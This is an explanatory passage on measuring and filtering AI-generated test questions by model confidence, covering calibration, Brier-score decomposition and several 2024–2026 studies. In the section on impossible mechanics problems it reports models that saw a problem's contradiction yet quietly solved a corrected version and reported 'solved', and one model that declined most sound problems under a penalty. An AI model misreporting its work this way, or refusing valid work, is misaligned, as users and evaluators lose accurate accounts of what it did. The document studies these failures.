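| Token probability | 0.80 | 0.11 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Text classifier | 0.80 | 0.30 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Trained head | 0.88 | 0.22 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |

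Stated confidence tied for the lowest calibration error, but no threshold on it reached even 90% accuracy. The model used only eight different values across all its answers. A threshold of 0.5 accepted nearly everything, and 82% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 80% overall. (The overall figure is slightly lower here because asking for a score changed some of the answers.)

The trained head had a calibration error three times as large and was by far the best filter.

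Token probability lost most of its usefulness as a filter when the target accuracy rose from 90% to 95%. In the earlier bell-curve example, a score with an AUROC of 0.80 kept about 38% of items when raising accuracy from 80% to 95%. Token probability has the same AUROC and nearly the same starting accuracy, but it kept only 15.4% because too many of its highest-scoring answers were wrong. Relying on AUROC alone can therefore lead to overestimating how many items a strict filter will keep.

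Token probability also depends on which tokens are included. Gemma's replies contained formatting and a longer explanation as well as the short answer that counted. When Alves and Vermeersch averaged token probability over the whole reply, the AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.64.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score reflects both calibration and separation, and Alves and Vermeersch used a standard formula to tell the two apart. The formula groups answers into bins by score, as ECE does:

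$$\text{Brier}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\mathrm{conf}_b-\mathrm{acc}_b)^2-\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\mathrm{acc}_b-a)^2+a(1-a)$$

Here $a$ is the overall share of right answers. The first sum is the reliability error, which is the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, squared and averaged. The second sum is the resolution, which measures how far the accuracy of each bin is from the overall accuracy. High resolution means that the score has sorted answers into groups that differ in how often they are right. The last term depends only on how many answers are right, so no score can change it. (The formula is exact when all the scores in a bin are the same, and otherwise approximate.)

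In the example from the start of this article, seven of the ten answer keys were right: all four scored 0.9, two of the four scored 0.8, and one of the two scored 0.5. The reliability error is 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.2 × 0² = 0.04. The resolution is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.4 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.06. The last term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the Brier score is 0.04 − 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.19, as before. A constant score of 0.7 has no reliability error and no resolution, so its Brier score is 0.21.

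The same split explains the results for Gemma:

| Score | Reliability error | Resolution | Brier score | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 81% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Stated confidence | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Separate judging call | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Laya | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Token probability | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Trained head | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

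Before recalibration, the trained head had about the same Brier score as a constant prediction, because its large reliability error cancelled out its resolution. The head was underconfident, partly because its training gave extra weight to wrong answers. Recalibration with a monotonic mapping removed nearly all of the reliability error and gave the head the lowest Brier score of all.

Stated confidence had almost no reliability error, so recalibration did not help it. Perfect separation would have given a resolution of about 0.16, equal to the last term of the formula. The head achieved about two fifths of that, and stated confidence achieved less than a tenth.

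Laya's scores, unlike Gemma's stated confidence, spread over a continuous range, and they were close to the true frequencies throughout. Laya still kept only 0.2% of answers at 95% accuracy. More distinct values don't help if too many wrong answers have high scores.

### New questions and new thresholds

Alves and Vermeersch chose the thresholds in their main comparison using the same answers they then counted, which can inflate the results. To check, they chose each threshold on nine tenths of the answers and tested it on the rest. The trained head still met every target and kept about as many answers. One text classifier reached only 94.2% accuracy with a threshold set for 97%, nearly twice the intended error rate. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) reports a larger effect for the model Kev-9B, which appeared to keep 12% of decisions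 at a 5% error rate but kept only 2% with a threshold set in advance on other data.

They also tested the scores on 8,724 questions from six datasets not used to train any of them. Gemma answered 65% of these correctly. The head's AUROC fell only from 0.88 to 0.83, but the share of answers it could keep at 95% accuracy fell from 62.1% to 20.7%, even with a new threshold chosen on the new answers. No other score could keep more than 0.4% at that accuracy.

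Much of this loss would have occurred even if the ranking had stayed the same. Going from 81% accuracy to 95% requires right answers to pass about 4.5 times as often as wrong ones, while going from 65% to 95% requires them to pass about 10 times as often. The more wrong keys a model writes, therefore, the better the score must separate right answers from wrong ones. Keeping the old threshold of 0.5 would not have helped, because the accuracy of the answers accepted at that threshold fell from 95% to 88%.

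These results come from one small model, and a larger one might state its confidence better. The questions also differ from most test items because nearly all the answers are phrases in a passage given to the model. On the 164 TruthfulQA questions, where the model had to rely on its own knowledge, the trained head had an AUROC of 0.62 and the separate judging call had one of 0.66, but the sample was too small to tell which was better. The head's large advantage may therefore not extend to questions that test knowledge or reasoning.

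### Scores with only a few values

Score collapse, in which a model uses only a few confidence values, is not limited to small models. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, tested nine models on up to three sets of yes-or-no questions. Stated confidence gave between 1 and 13 usable thresholds for each model and set. GPT-4o mini used only two levels on one set, so a designer might have had no threshold that kept, for example, the best 70% of answers.

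Sun and colleagues report that stated confidence ranked cases surprisingly well despite this. But they measured how well a score ranked questions whose answer is "yes" above those whose answer is "no", not how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones. GPT-5 nano gave the same confidence for nearly every answer, so its score could not separate right answers from wrong ones. It still got about 0.81 on this measure, compared with about 0.64 for random scores.

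Calling a model more times can produce more distinct confidence values. Sun and colleagues asked each model ten rewordings of a question, or ten simpler questions about it, and trained a small classifier to combine the replies. The simpler questions produced up to 282 distinct values, but the ranking did not always improve. With ten rewordings, Llama-3.1-8B's ranking score rose from 0.799 to 0.952 on one set, where its accuracy had been low, and fell from 0.943 to 0.790 on another, where its accuracy had been high.

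Changing the confidence scale helps only a little. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for their confidence on different scales. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model used between 15 and 28 different values, and its three most common values made up 78–92% of its replies. A scale from 0 to 20 separated right from wrong answers slightly better for every model. On a scale from 60 to 100, replies still clustered near the top. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), the open model Qwen3-32B used seven values on a scale from 0 to 9 and mostly chose 8 or 9.

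Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 for 68% of its answers in Dai and Wang's experiment, and 79% of those were right. Its overall accuracy was 78%. The strictest possible threshold, which accepts only answers with a confidence of 100, would therefore have discarded about a third of its answers and raised accuracy by about one percentage point. Dai and Wang report an AUROC of 0.79 for this model, but if all these figures described a single set of answers, the AUROC could not exceed about 0.57. The figures are averages over three datasets, which might account for some of the difference.

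Small models can be even worse. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 87% to 97% of stated confidences were at the top of the scale, and AUROCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.68. A prompt with ten verbal categories did not solve the problem. With that prompt, most of the models could no longer answer the questions properly, and their accuracy fell from 59–76% to below 5%.

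### Stated confidence, agreement and token probability

If stated confidence is too coarse, a designer can instead use token probabilities or agreement between repeated answers. *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) compared all three methods on open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, testing three models on 1,000 questions from each of two trivia sets. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.79 for agreement among ten sampled answers grouped by meaning.

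The best score used only the model's probabilities for the first meaningful token of the answer. It is high when nearly all the probability is on one token and low when the probability is spread over many. Its average AUROC was 0.82, and it needed one answer per question instead of eleven. Combining it with agreement among sampled answers raised the AUROC by only 0.02, so for short factual answers, repeated sampling seems to measure mostly the same uncertainty but takes much more compute.

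Stated confidence was not always the worst score, since it beat the first-token score by 0.002 for one model on one of the trivia sets. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), the choice of measurement can also change which score looks better, even for the same answers.

Like agreement, the first-token score misses errors the model makes confidently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. A filter with an 80% agreement threshold would have accepted all of these errors. The error rate depends heavily on how hard the questions are, and agreement was still somewhat related to accuracy in every case the paper tested.

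### Thresholds on recent large models

ffrench-Constant and colleagues found no score collapse in Claude Opus 4.6 on ConfidenceBench. The model used the whole range of confidence, and its answers were right more often at each higher level. A filter needs scores like these, but the researchers did not apply a threshold to them.

Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, ranked answers from 20 models by confidence, then removed the least confident first and measured the accuracy of the rest. Each model answered 524 questions on subjects such as learning, attention and social reasoning. After each answer, it chose whether to keep or withdraw the answer and whether to bet on it. These two choices gave a four-level confidence score.

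| Model | Accuracy, all answers | Top 80% | Top 50% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.7% | 96.6% | 97.7% | 0.717 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.4% | 95.7% | 97.0% | 0.646 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.7% | 95.5% | 96.9% | 0.617 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 95.0% | 94.3% | 0.522 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.3% | 81.7% | 71.0% | 0.031 |

Filtering clearly helped for the Claude models and GPT-5.4. Discarding the least confident fifth of Sonnet 4.6's answers cut its error rate from 7.3% to 3.4%. Of the most confident 30% of its answers, 98.7% were right. The exact figures for small shares should be treated with some caution. The score has only four levels, so taking exactly the top 30% can mean choosing among answers with the same score, which a real filter could not do.

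Sonnet's confidence also distinguished correct from incorrect answers much better on some tasks than others. Its AUROC was 0.965 on tasks that involved planning and self-control, but 0.485, slightly worse than chance, on tasks that required it to regulate its performance in advance.

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.6% of its answers, and those it withdrew were right as often as those it kept. This fits its many scores of 100 in Dai and Wang's experiment. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew most of its answers, and 98.6% of the withdrawn ones were right, compared with 25.3% of those it kept. It may have misunderstood the instruction, since reversing its choices would have filtered the answers well. Someone who trusted the score without checking any answers would have kept mostly errors.

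*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tested five confidence thresholds on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, using the 817 multiple-choice questions in TruthfulQA. Before answering, each model listed the facts it would need and rated its confidence in each from 0 to 1. It answered only if the average rating was at or above the threshold. The table shows averages over the 11 models.

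| Threshold | Questions answered | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (step-by-step reasoning) | 100% | 86.9% |
| 0.50 | 94.5% | 88.5% |
| 0.60 | 94.4% | 88.6% |
| 0.70 | 94.3% | 88.6% |
| 0.80 | 93.7% | 88.8% |
| 0.90 | 87.6% | 89.7% |

The thresholds from 0.50 to 0.70 gave almost identical results because few average ratings fell between them. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 had the largest effect, but it improved accuracy by less than one point and lowered retention by six points.

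At a threshold of 0.90, accuracy improved for all 11 models. However, they had answered 69% of the declined questions correctly without the filter. If they had declined questions at random, that figure would have been about 87%, so the ratings carried some information, though not much. With perfect ratings, the models could have declined the same number of questions and got about 99% of the rest right.

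Şenol's method also changes how the model answers, because the final prompt includes the facts the model was confident about. This probably made little difference, because removing the declined questions from the unfiltered results would by itself have raised accuracy to about 89.5%, close to the 89.7% Şenol measured.

Mistral 7B, a small model, did as well as GPT-5.5. When the models answered directly, without a filter or step-by-step reasoning, eight of the 11 scored between 89.0% and 89.2%. Such different models would not normally score so similarly. Perhaps about a tenth of the answers recorded as correct are wrong or disputable. If so, strong models would lose marks for right answers that they gave confidently, and no confidence threshold could remove those apparent errors. A fault in the experiment could also produce this pattern.

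Five of the models had more room to improve on 300 ordinary factual questions with short written answers, and a threshold of 0.90 raised their average accuracy from 58.8% to 67.0% while keeping 83% of the answers. But the models rated the facts before they answered, so the rating is closer to Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) than to a check of an answer key.

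## Experiments on generated and deliberately flawed questions

The threshold experiments so far used questions that people wrote, so a low score usually indicated that the model had erred on a sound question. Generated questions can be faulty, and few researchers have tested whether a confidence threshold removes the faulty ones. The most direct test comes from Wei and colleagues, whose wetlands question served as an example earlier.

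### From 8,200 questions to 3,205

The researchers took 41 learning objectives from Advanced Placement Environmental Science, a university-level course taught in American secondary schools, and had Phi-2 write 200 multiple-choice questions for each. The mechanical rules cut these 8,200 questions to 6,043, and the confidence threshold of 0.9 then cut those to 3,426.

The last step checked whether each question fitted its learning objective. Phi-2 calculated how much more probable the question's text became when each objective preceded it, and a question stayed only if its own objective raised the probability more than any of the other 40. This removed another 221 questions and left 3,205, or 39% of the original set.

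To find out what the threshold contributed, Wei and colleagues varied it from 0.2 to 0.95 and had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, answer the questions that passed. They measured how well Phi-2's answers matched Gemini's with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the two models give the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each model picks each letter. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

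With no threshold, all 6,043 questions stayed and kappa was 0.67. At a threshold of 0.95, an average of 2,856 questions stayed and kappa was 0.91. If both models spread their answers evenly over the four original options, they would agree by chance 25% of the time. The two kappas would then mean that the models gave the same answer on about 75% and 93% of questions.

On that assumption, questions on which Phi-2 and Gemini agreed passed the strictest threshold about 4.5 times as often as the rest. If agreement with Gemini meant that a key was right, this would be nearly enough to raise key accuracy from 80% to 95%. But the models had also agreed on more than half of the 3,187 questions that the threshold removed (roughly 1,900).

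### What seven teachers found

Wei and colleagues also had seven middle-school science teachers answer some of the questions that survived all three filters. They picked eight learning objectives at random and took eight questions for each. Each teacher answered all 64 questions, with "none of the above" as an extra option, and then judged whether each question tested a particular learning objective. The teachers received $25 for 30 minutes of work, or about 28 seconds per question for both tasks.

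Phi-2's answer matched the teachers' majority vote on 58 of the 64 questions, or 90.6% (95% confidence interval 81% to 96%, Wilson's method). The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because the questions come in groups of eight on the same objective. Most teachers judged that one question had no right option. At least one teacher chose "none of the above" on ten others, but the majority chose one of the original options for each of those.

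Gemini matched the teachers' majority answer on 57 questions and differed on seven, while Phi-2 differed on six. On four questions, both models chose the same option and disagreed with the teachers. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have overlapped on fewer than one question on average.

These four questions are a problem for the threshold sweep, which treats a match between Phi-2 and Gemini as a sign of quality. Discarding every question on which the models disagreed would have removed only two of Phi-2's six apparent errors, along with about three questions it had answered correctly. The share matching the teachers would have risen only from 91% to about 93%. However, the teachers were working quickly, so on some of the four questions the majority may have been wrong and the two models and a minority of teachers right.

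The learning objectives caused more problems than the answers. Half of the questions appeared with the objective Phi-2 had written them for, and the majority decided that 11 of those 32 questions did not test their objective. All 11 had passed both the confidence threshold and the check designed to catch this fault.

### How far the result supports the filter

The teachers saw none of the questions the threshold discarded, so the study gives neither of the two pass rates needed to judge the filter. If 85% of the keys were right before filtering, a result of 58 out of 64 would be consistent with either a useful filter or one that did nothing. The sweep makes it unlikely that the filter did nothing, since Phi-2 matched a much stronger model far more often on the questions it was confident about. But Wei and colleagues did not measure difficulty, so some of that gain may come from discarding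 hard questions.

It is also not entirely clear which answer they tested. Their rule does not require the top option to match the recorded key, although they write that they want "the generated answer" to lead the other options. They also do not say whether they compared Gemini's and the teachers' answers with the key or with the answer Phi-2 gave when it checked the question. If they used Phi-2's answer from the check, a question with a wrong key would count as a success whenever that answer was right.

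Using Phi-2 as the checker may not save much money. Gemini's review of the 64 questions cost less than $1, so at that rate it could have answered all 6,043 for under $95. Wei and colleagues suggest that future work have a small model write the questions and a large one check them. The four shared errors suggest that this arrangement would still miss a good share of the wrong answer keys.

All of these experiments measured confidence as option probability, taken from a small model whose next-token probabilities are available. They provide little evidence about the confidence that a large commercial model states as a number.

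### Filters whose discarded items people checked

Some researchers have had people judge both the items a filter kept and the items it rejected, though mostly with filters that give a yes or no instead of a confidence score. Jonker, Martins and Matos (2026), in *BioGraphletQA*, had a 70-billion-parameter model write biomedical questions and answers from small pieces of a database of drugs, genes and diseases. A model then filtered the pairs by judging whether each question made sense, answering it, and comparing its answer with the recorded one. Only 45% of the pairs passed.

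An expert who did not know which pairs had passed the filter rated 106 of them. The accepted pairs scored consistently high and the rejected ones scored poorly, which is good evidence that the filter worked. However, the expert was one of the paper's authors, and the rejected group was small. The filter also seems to have discarded many pairs for a reason unrelated to quality. In 17,101 cases, about 12% of its removals, the software could not read the format of the model's verdict.

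In another blind check, most of the questions that a filter discarded were good. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes using ChatGPT-4o to flag ambiguous wording in generated comparison questions, such as whether one town lies south of another. One of the researchers labelled 400 newly generated questions without seeing the filter's verdicts, and judged 73 of the 118 flagged questions clear and only 11 of the 282 passed questions ambiguous. The researchers found this acceptable because they had questions to spare and mainly wanted to keep ambiguous ones out.

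A second filter can also add very little to a first. *PADMÉ* (2026) covers a different kind of generated data, pairs of AI agents' attempts at a task, each pair labeled with the better attempt. Three people judged each of 150 pairs. Of the 36 pairs that the first filter rejected, 14 had valid labels. The second filter rejected ten more, of which eight (80%) were valid, close to the 84.6% among the pairs it kept. From these counts, the first filter raised the share of valid labels from 73% to 84%, and the second raised it by less than half a point.

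*ScIRGen* (2025) tests a form of confidence filtering against human labels, with encouraging results. The filter is applied to answers that a model has generated from scientific papers. It compares the probability a model gives the recorded answer when it sees only the question with the probability when it also sees the source text. If the answer is faithful to the source, the source should make it more probable. Human annotators judged 86% of the answers right before filtering and 95% afterwards, so right answers must have passed about three times as often as wrong ones. Using GPT-4 to grade the answers instead raised the share only to 89%.

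This score has two advantages over Phi-2's. It applies to the recorded answer itself, and the source text gives the checker information beyond what it learned in training. However, it needs a source for every question and cannot detect errors in the source.

A checker trained for the task can also work. *Q-NL Verifier* (2025) scores how well a question in plain English matches the formal database query behind it. On 300 hand-assessed pairs, dropping those that scored below 0.6 improved accuracy on every dataset, with the largest gains where the original quality was worst.

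### Stated confidence on generated questions

No published experiment appears to have filtered generated test questions at different thresholds of the model's stated confidence and had people check both the questions kept and those rejected. This filter would be the easiest for most designers to use, but its effect on generated questions is largely unmeasured.

In the closest case, *ALoFTRAG* (Devine, 2025), the open model Qwen2-7B wrote a question and answer about each reference text, then rated the quality of both from 0 to 10. It rated questions on whether they were answerable and fluent, and answers on whether they were true and fluent. The filter kept pairs in which both ratings were at least 8.

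On average, the filter removed only 2.4% of question-answer pairs because of the question and 1.4% because of the answer. If 80% of a set's answer keys were right and all of the roughly 4% of items discarded had wrong keys, removing them would raise key accuracy only to about 83%.

Devine used the pairs to train the same model to answer questions from documents, and the filter did not help there either. Across 20 datasets, the trained model answered an average of 78.0% of questions correctly with the filter and 78.7% without it. It cited the right document 77.7% of the time with the filter and 82.9% without. Removing so few pairs seems unlikely to lower citation accuracy by five points, so something else may have differed between the training runs. These results are also for training data, where some wrong answers do little harm.

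Some pipelines set a threshold on stated confidence. *UniDG* (2026), a project on images of product defects, has several models describe each image and state their confidence from 0 to 1, then drops descriptions rated below 0.8. The threshold is meant to save computation, and a separate verifier then grades the remaining descriptions.

### Questions that GPT-4 answered wrongly

An older study, *Exploring Large Language Models for Evaluating Automatically Generated Questions* (Dittel, Clark and colleagues, 2024), tested whether a capable model gets the question right, which is a cruder signal. The study came from the textbook company VitalSource. The company's software makes practice questions by blanking out a word in a textbook sentence, without using a language model. It withdraws a question if students' average score is too low, or if more than one of the first 100 students gives it a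 thumbs down.

The study covered 54 chemistry questions, each answered by about 118 students on average. People had reviewed and approved all 54, but 27 met the company's criteria for withdrawal. GPT-4 answered 43 questions correctly and 11 wrongly. Eight of those 11 met the withdrawal criteria.

| | Due for withdrawal | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 right | 19 | 24 |
| GPT-4 wrong | 8 | 3 |

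Dittel and colleagues stress that 73% of the questions GPT-4 answered wrongly were withdrawn, and that this check found 30% of the bad questions. The check looks weaker as a filter, because keeping only the questions GPT-4 answered correctly would have let through 70% of the bad ones and raised the share of acceptable questions only from 50% to 56%. With so few questions, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 18% of the time.

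The examples are more informative than the totals. In one question, the missing word was in the phrase "characteristic ______ of waves". The textbook's word was "phenomenon", but GPT-4 wrote "property", which fits equally well. Its supposed error exposed a real fault in the question, which had two right answers. In another, the missing word was in "hydrogen ______ molecule". GPT-4 correctly supplied "peroxide", but several students disliked the question because the sentence was only an illustration and not worth remembering, a fault that no measure of confidence in the answer would detect.

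When GPT-4 also saw the paragraph around the sentence, it got 46 questions right and found only six of the 27 bad ones. The criteria for a bad question are also debatable, since 21 of the 27 counted as bad because of low student scores, and some of those may have been sound but hard.

### Sound and impossible versions of one problem

Researchers can plant faults in questions themselves, so that nobody has to decide afterwards which generated questions are faulty. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) does this in a simple way, by making "none of the above" the right answer to exam questions. A small OpenAI model then gave its chosen option a lower probability in most subjects, which a filter would need to detect the flaw, but in college mathematics the probability rose by about 1%.

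Yang and Wang (2026) planted faults that are harder to notice. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, they tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. The problems in each pair differ in one given value or assumption, which makes the second physically impossible. Two independent solvers checked every answer and every fault.

In one pair of problems, a loaded beam rests on a bed that can push it up but cannot pull it down. The loads make the left end rise by 3.49 mm. The sound version includes a gauge reading that agrees with this, while the impossible version gives a reading of 2.84 mm downwards. The prompt did not mention that problems might be faulty, but each reply had to end with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve".

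GPT-6-Astra answered "cannot solve" and explained the contradiction. Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed out the contradiction, but ignored the gauge, solved the corrected problem and reported "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 took the false reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down, and Claude Haiku 4.5 based its whole answer on that reading.

Fable's reply was typical of the recent models' failures. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems. According to AI raters, all 12 replies mentioned the fault, and 11 gave the answer to a corrected problem. Software that reads only the status would record all 12 as solved. A confidence filter could fail in the same way, since a checker may be confident in its answer to the repaired question. If the model that wrote the key made the same repair, the two answers would match. Yang and Wang did not ask the models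 for their confidence, so this is a guess.

Solving problems and rejecting impossible ones were partly separate skills. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 sound problems and rejected 28 of 30 impossible ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected 7. A good score on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will notice flawed ones.

The results also varied between runs. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in three runs, then only 12 about a day later with the same prompts. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the company had changed the model or whether the model's results normally vary that much. A pass rate that a designer measures once may not hold the next day.

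When the status options were changed to "solved" and "flawed", with a request to name the defect, Opus 5 rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 12, and Opus 4.8 also rejected all 30, up from nine. But Opus 4.8 solved fewer of the sound versions, down from 24 to 19, as did Sonnet 5.5, down from 29 to 25.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Later in October, Yang and Wang (2026) continued this work in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*. They tested 12 models on beams under load and on spinning disks, some within their physical limits and some beyond the point of collapse or bursting. The sound and impossible problems came from the same generator but were not matched pairs.

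In the table, each model serves as a filter that keeps every problem it does not decline. The table covers the nine models that replied to every problem. The prompts included no penalty or warning.

| Model | Sound problems kept (of 38) | Impossible problems kept (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 38 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 38 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 38 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 38 | 3 |
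| Claude Fable 5.1 | 38 | 6 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 20 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38 | 33 |

The top three made no mistakes, which is far better than any confidence score described so far, but zero out of 38 is still compatible with a true pass rate of up to about 8%. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 were nearly useless as filters. Both accepted beams loaded 10% to 30% beyond collapse, even though they could calculate the limits with a typical error of at most 0.014% when asked for them separately.

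Yang and Wang then gave eight of the models a scoring rule, which in effect asked each model to apply a confidence threshold to itself. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost nine, and "cannot solve" scored zero. For a model with probability $p$ of being right, the expected score from answering is

$$p-9(1-p)=10p-9$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.9. The prompt also told the models directly to answer only if they were more than 90% confident.

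Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 both declined all 18 impossible disks, up from five and nine respectively, and neither declined a sound disk. Only the result for Opus 4.8 remained statistically significant after correction for the study's 40 comparisons. The gains on beams varied by model. Claude Haiku 5.5 had declined none of the 20 sound beams before the penalty but declined 16 under it, so using it as a filter would have discarded most of the good questions.

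The rule combines a penalty with a reminder that declining is allowed, so either could explain the gains. The models also never gave a confidence figure, so the experiment does not show whether their confidence was lower on the impossible problems.

### Asking about the fault directly

Asking a narrower question worked better than the penalty. On 80 new problems, Yang and Wang compared requesting a full answer with asking, in a separate call, only whether the beam could carry the load or the disk could reach the speed. With one of the full-answer formats, Opus 5 accepted 21 of 40 impossible problems. With the narrow question, it rejected all 40 and none of the sound ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which received only the beams, also made no mistakes on the narrow question. GPT-6-Luna declined at least half of the sound disks when asked for full answers and none when asked only whether the speed was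 possible, but it still missed six of the 20 impossible disks.

This favours using a separate call to check whether a question is well posed, rather than inferring it from the model's confidence in an answer. Such a check is harder for a test designer, because the researchers knew which limit to ask about, whereas a generated question may have a fault that nobody expected.

A general instruction may sometimes be enough to make models reject flawed problems. In their first study, Yang and Wang told five Claude models to check each problem for missing, contradictory or impossible data, and the models rejected 43 of 45 impossible versions. When the prompt combined that instruction with the option to reply "flawed", five of the models they tested also began to reject sound problems.

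## What filtering does to difficulty

A filter that removes questions with wrong answer keys will usually remove some sound questions too. The invented 1,000-item example assumed that this loss is greatest among hard questions, with only half of the sound ones passing. One way to test that assumption is to run a filter on questions that people wrote and checked, where nearly every rejection is a mistake.

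### A control on 500 human-written problems

Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *FLAMES*, a study of generated mathematics problems for training models, on a filter that asks a model whether a problem is solvable. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small open model specialised in mathematics, to judge the 500 problems in MATH-500, which have difficulty levels from 1 to 5.

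| Level | Problems | Judged solvable | Pass rate | Share of set before | Share of set after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 43 | 37 | 86.0% | 8.6% | 10.6% |
| 2 | 90 | 75 | 83.3% | 18.0% | 21.5% |
| 3 | 105 | 81 | 77.1% | 21.0% | 23.2% |
| 4 | 128 | 88 | 68.8% | 25.6% | 25.2% |
| 5 (hardest) | 134 | 68 | 50.7% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| All | 500 | 349 | 69.8% | 100% | 100% |

The filter rejected 151 of the 500 problems, and 66 of those were at the hardest level. The judge could probably have solved many of the rejected problems. It solves 83.6% of the full MATH test set, so if it does about as well on these 500, at least 14% of the 500 are problems it can solve but labeled unsolvable.

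The judge in this filter sees only the problem, without an answer key, and gives a yes-or-no verdict with no confidence score or threshold, so the pass rates in the table don't predict those of a confidence filter. But a confidence filter would probably also remove more of the hard problems. A yes-or-no verdict works much like a self-check with the threshold fixed at 0.5, and if a model's confidence falls as problems get harder, a threshold at any level will tend to have this effect. This may explain part of the rise in agreement that Wei and colleagues found when they raised their threshold. A stronger judge would probably pass more of these 500 problems, but testing strong models requires problems that are hard for them too.

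The control gives the pass rate for sound problems only. When Seegmiller and colleagues ran the same filter on 150,000 generated problems, 47% passed. The lower rate could mean that many generated problems were faulty, or just that they were harder, since the generator added reasoning steps to existing problems.

Before filtering, a designer can run a similar control on human-written questions with known difficulty levels, then use the pass rates to decide how many questions to generate at each level. With the pass rates in the table, they would have to generate 1.7 times as many problems at level 5 as at level 1 to end up with equal numbers of each.

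### An older test of self-evaluation

Filters can also fail on hard questions by accepting too much. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge whether its own answers were right, using 100 questions from each of several sets. Three of the sets were mathematical, covering grade-school problems (GSM8K), competition problems (MATH) and university-level problems that require theorems (TheoremQA). The first and last columns below are calculated from the paper's other figures.

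| Question set | Answers that were right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Verdicts that were correct | Accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93% | 99.2% | 84.4% | 93.7% | 94% |
| MATH | 55% | 91.1% | 53.9% | 70.7% | 67% |
| TheoremQA | 44% | 94.5% | 76.8% | 54.7% | 49% |

GPT-4's verdicts on its own answers became less reliable as the problems got harder, mainly because it made more mistakes and still accepted most of its answers. On the grade-school problems, accepting every answer would have given almost the same share of correct verdicts. The self-check helped most as a filter on the competition problems, which were of middling difficulty.

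GPT-4 is long out of date, but it still matters that its errors differ from those of the solvability filter. It accepted more than 90% of its right answers even on the hardest set, so filtering would have kept most of the hard questions. But about half of the answers it accepted on that set were wrong.

### How often a model solves a generated problem

When a model generates the problems, a low score is often a sign that the problem itself is flawed. In *SPARQ*, Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025) had one model write mathematics problems with solutions and a smaller model attempt each problem 16 times. The solve rate is the share of attempts that reached the recorded answer. To estimate how many problems were sound, they had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer about 1,000 of them and counted a problem as valid if Gemini's answer matched the recorded one. Problems with lower solve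 rates were valid less often.

Some trend like this is inevitable, because attempts seldom reach an answer that is wrong. The validity labels also depend on agreement between models. If Gemini failed on some hard but sound problems, they would be labeled invalid, making hard problems look worse than they are.

The trend also holds only on average, as some of the paper's examples show. One problem asks for the smallest base in which the number 1,000 has exactly four digits. The recorded answer, 6, is right, but only four of the 16 attempts reached it. Another problem involves three polynomials, with 2x²f′(x) − 3xg(x) = h′(x), and asks for the lowest possible degree of g when h has degree 6. The recorded answer is 4, and nine of the 16 attempts agreed. But f can supply the highest power by itself, so g can be a constant and the recorded answer is wrong. A solve-rate threshold of 0.5 would keep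 this problem and discard the first.

Manem, Brahma and colleagues (2025), in *SAND-Math*, used a stricter rule. They had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 write 23,437 problems and then solve each one twice more. They kept a problem only if the two new answers were identical, and used that answer as the key. This left 17,578 problems, or 75%.

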